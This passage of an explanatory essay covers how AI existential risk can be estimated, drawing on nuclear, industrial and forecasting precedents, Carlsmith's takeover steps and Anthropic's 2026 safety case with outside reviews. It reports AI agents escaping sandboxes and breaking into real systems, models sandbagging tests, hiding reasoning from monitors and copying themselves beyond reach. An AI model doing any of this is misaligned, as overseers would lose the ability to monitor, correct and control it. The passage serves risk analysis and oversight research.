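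One step in the reply is open to dispute. Some philosophers think people should treat their own existence, or the fact that they are one person among many, as evidence about how many people there are. If so, reasoning about an event that changes the number of observers could differ from reasoning about a coin. Thomas answers that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such speculation, though he acknowledges that this will be controversial. Critics would still have to explain what Jack knows about volcanoes that Jill doesn't. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, makes a related objection using the example of a planet where the colour of the sky is linked to past catastrophes. Its inhabitants can't learn anything about the danger from the colour that they don't already know from the historical record.

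If Thomas is right, people can count humanity's survival as ordinary evidence, and one common objection to the track-record argument fails. But the record for AI is very short, with only four years between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2026. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, four years without an extinction rule out only annual risks above about 53%. Even Jill, watching from Mars, would learn little from those years about an AI able to take over, because as far as anyone knows, Earth did not yet have one.

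## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

AI's short history is weak evidence about how likely an existential catastrophe is, but people have estimated the chance of unprecedented disasters before. They can model what would cause the disaster, study precursors (smaller events that share part of the causal path), or ask experts and practised forecasters for their judgement. Models have worked best where people understood the causes well, and nobody yet understands advanced AI that well.

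### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might ignite the air farther out, and so on around the world. In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a Los Alamos report. Their reasoning was probably similar to what had reassured their colleagues before the test.

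The physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which the air's electrons radiate energy away. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the burning dies out however it starts. They had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a reaction at every collision, which exaggerates the danger. They also exaggerated it by assuming that all the energy from each reaction stayed in the air.

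Even so, they found that losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, to a factor of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to use up more than a thousand tonnes of fission fuel to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to about that temperature, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

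The three physicists still recommended more research, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

The calculation was possible because physicists understood the forces between nuclei and could replace an unknown quantity with a value at least as bad as the truth. They could do this because there was a physical limit: a nucleus can't react more often than it collides. There is no comparable limit on how good an AI might be at planning or persuasion, so analysts who assume the worst about those abilities are already assuming that the AI can take over.

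### Reactor accidents before Three Mile Island

A nuclear power station has thousands of parts and can fail in many ways, so no single comparison of gains and losses can show that it is safe. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission tried to estimate the risk in the mid-1960s. One estimate, based on very little operating data, was that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another, which mixed data with judgement, put the chance per year between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The commission's staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

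Companies' figures were no better. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, complained of "fake probabilities". Other experts estimated the chance at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

In 1972, the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much larger study. His team used fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed for missiles ten years earlier. An analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as a loss of cooling, and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. If either of two rare faults is enough to cause the event, their probabilities roughly add. If both are needed and they are independent, their probabilities multiply. Analysts have to count shared causes separately,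 such as one careless repair that disables two pumps.

Rasmussen expected to confirm the usual assumption that the chance of a serious accident was about one in a million per reactor per year, and he gave roughly that figure in 1973, before his team had done much work on the fault trees. The 1974 draft study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000, about 60 times as high. Most of the danger came from small leaks, human error and faults with a shared cause, and much less from the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators.

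The final version appeared in 1975 and drew heavy criticism. In 1978, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's fault trees but found that it had understated its uncertainty and handled fires, earthquakes and human error poorly. The committee also thought the summary claimed far more than an analysis of only two reactors could support (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

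Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, though they had analysed a different make of reactor and had not described this exact sequence.

Their estimate of how often reactor cores melt has also proved fairly accurate. Cores have melted in five large power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate, and the count includes designs the study didn't cover. By comparison, the estimates from the 1960s had differed by a factor of trillions.

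### A fault tree for an AI takeover

Rasmussen's team could estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened because the individual failures that could lead to it had happened many times. Plants had records of valves sticking, pumps stopping and operators making mistakes, and the team had drawings that showed how a plant's parts fitted together.

In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith broke an AI catastrophe into similar steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

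| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People are able to build AI that plans strategically and is highly capable | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
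| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The steps make it easier to see where people disagree. Reviewers' own estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of nearly four million. Every number in the table is a judgement with no failure records behind it, so AI forecasting is roughly where reactor safety was before Rasmussen.

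*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) identifies some of the missing measurements. Commercial pressure and training may push AI towards pursuing goals consistently across many situations, but nobody has measured how strong that push is or how consistent an AI would have to be before it became dangerous. Trained systems will probably have values that differ somewhat from human ones, and nobody knows how small the difference must be for them to be safe. Without these measurements, it is hard to justify confidently predicting catastrophe or confidently ruling it out.

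Chin maps causal paths from AI systems to six kinds of catastrophe but does not try to quantify them. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap as what AI can do minus what people can control, but they point out that nobody can calculate it because neither quantity has an agreed unit.

Unlike a valve, a capable AI could also look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Leaving a failure route out of a fault tree doesn't make a valve more likely to fail that way, but a misaligned AI might choose that route because nobody was guarding it. Fault trees are more useful for analysing the safeguards, because a company can count how often a monitor misses a planted attack or a shutdown command fails. These rates may not hold, though, for an AI that deliberately evades the safeguards.

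### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's estimate is really the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. To get the probability people care about, they use a standard rule:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

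Suppose an expert report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe.

- The sound case contributes 0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000, or just under one in a billion.
- The flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

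A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a slip can kill a patient, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests checking three parts of an argument separately: its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If each part is 99.9% likely to be adequate, given that the parts before it are, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of a flaw. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test expected a yield of about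 6 megatons and got 15, because their model wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react.

Allowing for a flaw in the argument should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion. In general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate this small can fall by at most one in a billion and could rise by far more. If an argument concludes that disaster is nearly certain, allowing for a flaw should lower the estimate for the same reason.

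Any argument may be flawed, but Ord and colleagues argue that adding a second, independent one reduces the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. As with safeguards, this works only if the arguments don't share a mistake.

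Extremely small estimates are therefore much less informative than they look. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, below 10^−40. If that argument had the same chance of a flaw as the one in the example, and the same risk if flawed, the total risk would still be about one in a million, whether the original figure was 10^−40 or 10^−12.

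For AI, the chance of a flawed argument is much larger. Suppose a company argues that its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is about 1%, and it would still be about 1% if the company had argued for 1 in a billion. To reduce it, the company would have to make the argument more reliable or add protection that works even if the argument is wrong.

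Pessimists have to make the same correction. If an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were flawed, the overall estimate is about 71%. In both examples, the 5% has to come from outside the argument.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

One place to look is in events that almost became disasters. In 1978 the Lewis committee recommended that the NRC analyse such events with Rasmussen's methods, and the commission set up a programme to do so after Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works:

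1. Plants report equipment failures and other unusual events to the commission.
2. Reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports because they show no sign of serious danger.
3. For the rest, analysts take a computer model of the plant and mark whatever failed in the real event as having failed.
4. They use the model to calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was in those circumstances.

An event generally counts as a precursor if its chance of leading to core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that chance was at least one in a thousand. The worst on record was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the plant's cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency cooling. The commission estimates that the fire had a 40% chance of causing core damage.

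Precursors help because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose that 1,000 reactor-years produce 20 events, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage. The expected number of damaged cores is 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02, or one per 50,000 reactor-years. Using the observed count of 20 events makes the estimate less dependent on a model, but the 1 in 1,000 still comes from one. The rate of precursors at American plants has fallen significantly since 1969, and the commission treats this as only one input in judging whether the plants are safer.

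A precursor helps prevent an accident only if someone acts on it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor had the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. Operators cut off emergency cooling water too soon, but the reactor was running at low power and the core was unharmed. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned colleagues about the early cutoff in early 1978. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, 18 months after the Davis-Besse event.

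### Injury rates at Texas City

A low rate of small accidents can also give false comfort. In 1931, the insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many managers inferred that a site with few minor injuries was unlikely to have a disaster.

In 2004, BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had the lowest injury rate in its history, although three workers died there that year. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting one of its units overfilled a distillation tower. A gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Flammable liquid overflowed into an old venting system whose stack opened into the air. The liquid formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

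The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2007 investigation report that BP had relied on injury rates to measure safety while neglecting the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. The board also found much better evidence of the danger. Between 1994 and 2004, the same venting system released vapour clouds at or near ground level six times, and none exploded. If each cloud had a 1 in 10 chance of exploding, the chance of at least one explosion would have been 47%.

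The earlier vapour clouds were a guide to the danger of an explosion, because an explosion would begin in the same way and then need only a spark. Records of falls and cut hands did not help in judging that danger, because workers could avoid nearly all of these injuries while vapour kept escaping.

A small AI incident is evidence about a large one if the two share part of a causal path. The probability of a disaster is the chance that its early steps happen, multiplied by the chance that the remaining steps follow once they have. An incident that includes some of the early steps is evidence about how often those steps occur. It is evidence about the remaining steps only if we also know what stopped them and whether the same thing would stop a disaster.

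By this test, a chatbot that invents a refund policy provides almost no evidence about AI takeover. The agents that escaped from sandboxes or broke into real companies in 2026 are much more informative, since an AI trying to take over would probably also have to get past technical restrictions and avoid being stopped. But none of those agents gained lasting power. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had no apparent aim beyond the exercise and hid nothing, which probably limited the damage and made it easier to investigate. That would not protect anyone from an AI that did have a further aim.

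A lack of precursors is reassuring only for disasters that must produce visible ones first. A vapour explosion requires a leak, and a gradual loss of control would probably begin with people visibly handing over decisions. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it was sure of winning might give no such sign.

### What forecasters expect

People therefore still have to rely on judgement for much of the path. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't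 be more likely. The difference is as large as the first estimate, and it may come from the wording or from who happened to answer.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, spent months exchanging arguments. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The medians for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were 12% and about 2%.

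Exchanging arguments did little to bring the two groups closer together. The institute later chose 22 people with strongly opposed views and had them discuss AI for eight weeks. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. This is only a moderate reason to suspect that their estimates of catastrophe are also too low, because someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve can still be right about whether people can control it.

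In November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years, which is more recent and much more urgent than these forecasts. His warning deserves attention because he helped develop the training methods he is worried about and has followed their failures for years. But "high risk" could mean 10% or 60%. In 2023, when he put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%, he said that his numbers were imprecise and he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. The forecast will also be hard to mark right or wrong, because if he meant 20% and is correct, there will still most likely be no takeover by late 2029.

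### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is subjective judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

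They also argue that nobody can tell which forecasters are good at questions of this kind. A superforecaster's record comes mostly from fairly ordinary events, and a person can do well on those while being wrong by a factor of ten about very rare ones. With 100 independent questions like the one about AI extinction, the probability that at least one of the events would happen is about 95% if the true chance of each is 3%, and about 32% if it is 0.38%. So it would take on the order of a hundred such questions to tell the AI experts' estimate from the superforecasters', and humanity can't survive even one of the events.

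*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a general version of this objection with the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before its launch in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather might make the seals in its booster rockets fail. They had no large trials from which to calculate a probability. NASA launched anyway, the seals failed, and all seven astronauts died. People who manage risks often have only rough, disputed expert estimates, and they can't avoid using them because doing nothing is also a choice.

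The comparison is fair, but Boisjoly had better evidence than AI forecasters do. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, and the damage was especially bad after the coldest launch. This damage was a milder form of the failure that caused the disaster, whereas much of the path to an AI takeover is still conjecture.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers the worry that anyone could block anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That reply works against someone who accepts the estimates but thinks small risks don't matter. But Narayanan and Kapoor can respond that if the estimates are unreliable, nobody knows whether the true risk is tiny.

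The unreliability of these estimates matters less when a precaution costs little. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance means about 240 million. A precaution that cut the risk by one hundredth of its present level would save about 300,000 expected lives on the lower estimate. If it cost little, both groups in the tournament should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that make sense across the range of estimates.

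A long halt to advanced AI would be different, because it might delay medical treatments and other benefits for billions of people. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could think the halt clearly worthwhile, while someone who puts it at 0.12% could think it a serious mistake. No model, precursor or forecasting record is good enough to show which of them is right.

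## Who has to prove what before a risky step

When forecasts of catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold, evidence alone can't settle whether a company should release a more powerful AI system. The decision then depends partly on who has the burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence, because that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It also depends on the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be. The prosecution in a criminal trial has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the claimant in a typical civil case only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

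In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law required the company to submit evidence that the drug was safe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence thin and kept asking for more. She had no proof that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she didn't need it to withhold approval. By the time doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961, it had harmed thousands of babies there, but it had never gone on general sale in the United States.

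With asbestos, the burden of proof was on the regulator. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years gathering evidence and banned most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later, a court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not shown that a milder rule would be inadequate, even though nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

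Suppose a precaution that costs C would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking if p × L > C, or equivalently if p > C/L.

The larger the loss, the less evidence of danger people need before they act. Suppose a company could prevent a disaster by delaying a release at a cost of $100 million, and everyone initially puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000. A warning sign that is ten times as likely to appear if the disaster is coming as if it isn't would raise that chance to about 1 in 1,000.

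| Loss the delay would prevent | Chance of disaster that justifies the delay | Strength of warning sign needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Above 10% | About 1,100 times as likely if disaster is coming |
| $10 billion | Above 1% | About 100 times as likely |
| $100 billion | Above 0.1% | About 10 times as likely |
| $10 trillion | Above 0.001% | None, because 1 in 10,000 is already enough |

If the company has the burden of proof instead, it must show that the chance of the $10 trillion loss is below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 representative tests without a failure.

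The rule treats the precaution as all or nothing, but people can sometimes wait and learn. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 10 and has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100. Releasing now is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average, which is better than cancelling. But if a year's delay causes a loss of 1 and lets the company find out whether the system is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. If the possible loss were only 10, releasing now would be worth 9.5, so the company should release the system and learn from the result. The same reasoning can therefore favour learning by release when the possible harm is ordinary and waiting when it is catastrophic. Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it.

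### Unlimited losses

Some people value humanity's future so highly that they treat its loss as infinite. C/L is then zero, so even a tiny chance of extinction would justify any cost. By that reasoning, someone could demand that everyone stop broadcasting radio signals in case hostile aliens hear them.

One reply is that precaution can be justified without assuming an infinite loss. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, at an illustrative $1 million each, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A precaution that cost $1 trillion and removed one hundredth of the risk would then be worthwhile if the risk were above 1.25%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of 3% would justify this precaution, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. An expensive precaution that does little can therefore fail this test even with billions of lives at stake.

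Precautions can also create risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, since doing nothing is dangerous too. A halt to AI in one country might give the lead to a more careless developer elsewhere, or delay defences against an engineered pandemic. If a precaution lowers the chance of extinction by r but also raises it by s, it is worthwhile when (r − s) × L > C, where L is the loss from extinction and C is the cost of the precaution. When L is enormous, even a slight net reduction in the chance of extinction can justify almost any cost, but no value of L can justify a precaution that makes extinction more likely overall.

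The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would restrict worst-case reasoning to realistic threats, in situations where people lack reliable probabilities and have comparatively little to gain from taking the risk. This excludes threats from aliens, but an AI takeover is harder to dismiss because researchers can describe how it might happen and have seen AI agents take some of the early steps. Realistic threats can't be defined as those above a fixed probability, however, because many smaller risks can add up to a large one.

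### Criticism of OpenAI's position

OpenAI's 2025 statement on iterative deployment drew criticism about the burden of proof. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage praised most of the statement but objected to its account of GPT-2. Brundage, who was involved in the GPT-2 release, said the company's caution had nothing to do with a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. OpenAI had shared what it learned at each stage, as it now recommends.

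Brundage worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". That would place the burden on people who want caution and also hold them to a very high standard. Such a standard is hard to defend when C/L is tiny, though it can be sensible when a mistake would do little harm.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which represents only its author's views, argues for reversing the burden of proof. If a company believes its product could cause human extinction, the essay argues, the company has to demonstrate that it won't. OpenAI hopes that more intelligent AI will help align superintelligence, but acknowledges that nobody has proved this. The essay replies that an AI able to solve alignment might also be able to cause a global catastrophe, and that nobody knows how far apart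 those two levels of ability are.

The MIRI essay puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes practical sense because the developer has the model, the training records and the staff who understand them. But the essay doesn't set a standard of proof. No developer can prove that a risk is zero, so demanding certainty would amount to a permanent ban. If developers could choose the standard, requiring proof might change very little.

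Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often, with minor changes between them. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. His comment suggests that a company that wants to rely on the last model's record should show that the next model is similar in the ways that matter for safety.

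### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. For an existential risk, there might be no conclusive evidence until the catastrophe happens.

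*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a demand for strong evidence does not treat all risks equally. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and there are no records of unprecedented harms. The paper also points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. The MIRI essay makes the same comparison, quoting a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer.

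Despite this history, people who ask for evidence about AI aren't necessarily stalling. Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to gather more of it. They want the first AI regulations to make risks easier to identify and study, and they list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly argues for policies that generate evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that outside researchers have legal protection when they test models in good faith. They also note that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode.

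The precaution rule supports these policies because their costs are low. If a reporting requirement that costs a company $1 million is as effective as a delay that costs $100 million, it can be justified by a probability of danger one hundredth as high. But reporting alone doesn't prevent accidents. The warning from Davis-Besse didn't stop the accident at Three Mile Island. A rule that generates evidence works much better if it also specifies which findings require which response.

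### Resilience instead of restrictions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would respond to the same uncertainty by making society better at coping with harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call a risk speculative if people don't know whether it is zero but could find out through more observation or research. They think governments should not use speculative risks to justify drastic restrictions, such as allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI. Those restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure, which would make society more fragile if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

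They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Email providers can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, so improving the filters may be more effective than stopping every model from writing persuasive text. Governments can also strengthen computer security, fund research into AI's risks and help institutions adapt. These measures are useful even if the worst fears are mistaken, so justifying them takes less evidence of danger than justifying a ban.

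Part of their optimism comes from how slowly organisations adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt, but it offers little protection against a model that does harm inside the company that built it. Resilience also can't restore human control after an AI has permanently taken it, though it can make some steps towards a takeover harder, since an AI would have more trouble breaking into well-defended networks. Resilience works best against catastrophes people can survive and slow declines they can still reverse.

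### Safety cases

A company that accepts the burden of proof needs a way to organise its evidence. Engineers in several dangerous industries use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, a public inquiry recommended that the operators of British offshore platforms submit safety cases to a regulator. For an AI model, a company would take roughly these steps:

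1. State which model the case covers, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable.
2. List the ways in which the model could cause a catastrophe.
3. Argue that each is sufficiently unlikely, and break the argument into claims specific enough to check.
4. Give the evidence and assumptions behind each claim.
5. Ask reviewers to look for mistakes and missing dangers, and repeat the work when the model or its use changes.

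A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30 years. They set out to document its safety when they should have investigated it.

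*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments an AI developer could make, including an inability argument, which claims that the model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries. For example, to argue that a model can't shut down a power grid, a company could identify a skill the attack requires and test the model on an easier task that needs the same skill. If the model fails despite good tools and training, it probably can't carry out the attack. The argument doesn't hold if testers don't bring out the model's full ability or if the model deliberately underperforms.

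An inability argument also stops working once the model passes the easier task, and the company then needs another reason to think the model is safe. It can argue that safeguards such as monitoring would stop the model from causing harm even if it tried, or that the model has good motives and wouldn't try. An argument from good motives is harder to test because a model that only pretends to have them may behave just as well. As AI improves, companies therefore tend to lose the easiest safety arguments just as mistakes become more dangerous.

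### Anthropic's case for its own models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a long safety case of this kind. The report, published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It covers models including Mythos 5 and the slightly stronger Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally.

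Anthropic's argument about misalignment rests on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving noticeable signs. Anthropic also thinks that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment across a wide range of situations. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent or limit much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

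To combine these claims, Anthropic treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do without safeguards, times the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. For example, if a kind of misalignment had a 10% chance of existing and would do 1,000 units of harm without safeguards, and the safeguards prevented 90% of that harm, the expected harm would be 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 10 units.

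In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities. He notes, as Anthropic acknowledges, that much of the argument depends on the claim about covert capabilities. If a model could hide its reasoning and actions, the lack of observed scheming would be weak evidence of good motives. The case for good motives therefore rests partly on an inability argument, and could fail once models are able to hide their reasoning and actions.

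Mowshowitz also questions the distinction between misalignment that appears widely and misalignment that depends on circumstances. The second kind might appear only when a model is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain. He doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem, because it did not notice its models breaking into real systems during tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

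Anthropic makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. For reversible ones, it argues roughly that a misaligned model would have to try repeatedly, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. Suppose a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt. Over ten attempts, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one, after which staff can undo the damage and fix the model. But if the first attempt could do something irreversible, such as copying the model to computers beyond the company's reach, the monitor has only a 30% chance of catching it. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's argument about irreversible threats unconvincing.

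Safeguards also have to be switched on. According to the same document, Anthropic ran 133 million contractors' conversations with its models over eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web considers this disclosure more serious than the misalignment rating. A safety case that assumed the filters were on would have been wrong about those conversations, however good the filters were.

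### What outside reviewers saw

Outside review matters because a company has an interest in the conclusion of its own safety case. Anthropic showed METR full drafts of an earlier pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models (METR, 2025). When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report about automated research, it agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report didn't contain enough evidence to show this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

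This case shows that a conclusion can be right without meeting a standard of proof. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had considered only the evidence Anthropic presented. If a company can pass with an inadequate argument because its model happens to be safe, it learns little about how to make the case for a model that may not be safe.

The terms of review have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's misalignment argument for METR, using only the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. For the reviews of automated research that METR published in November, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on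 the removed information.

Those November reviews exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

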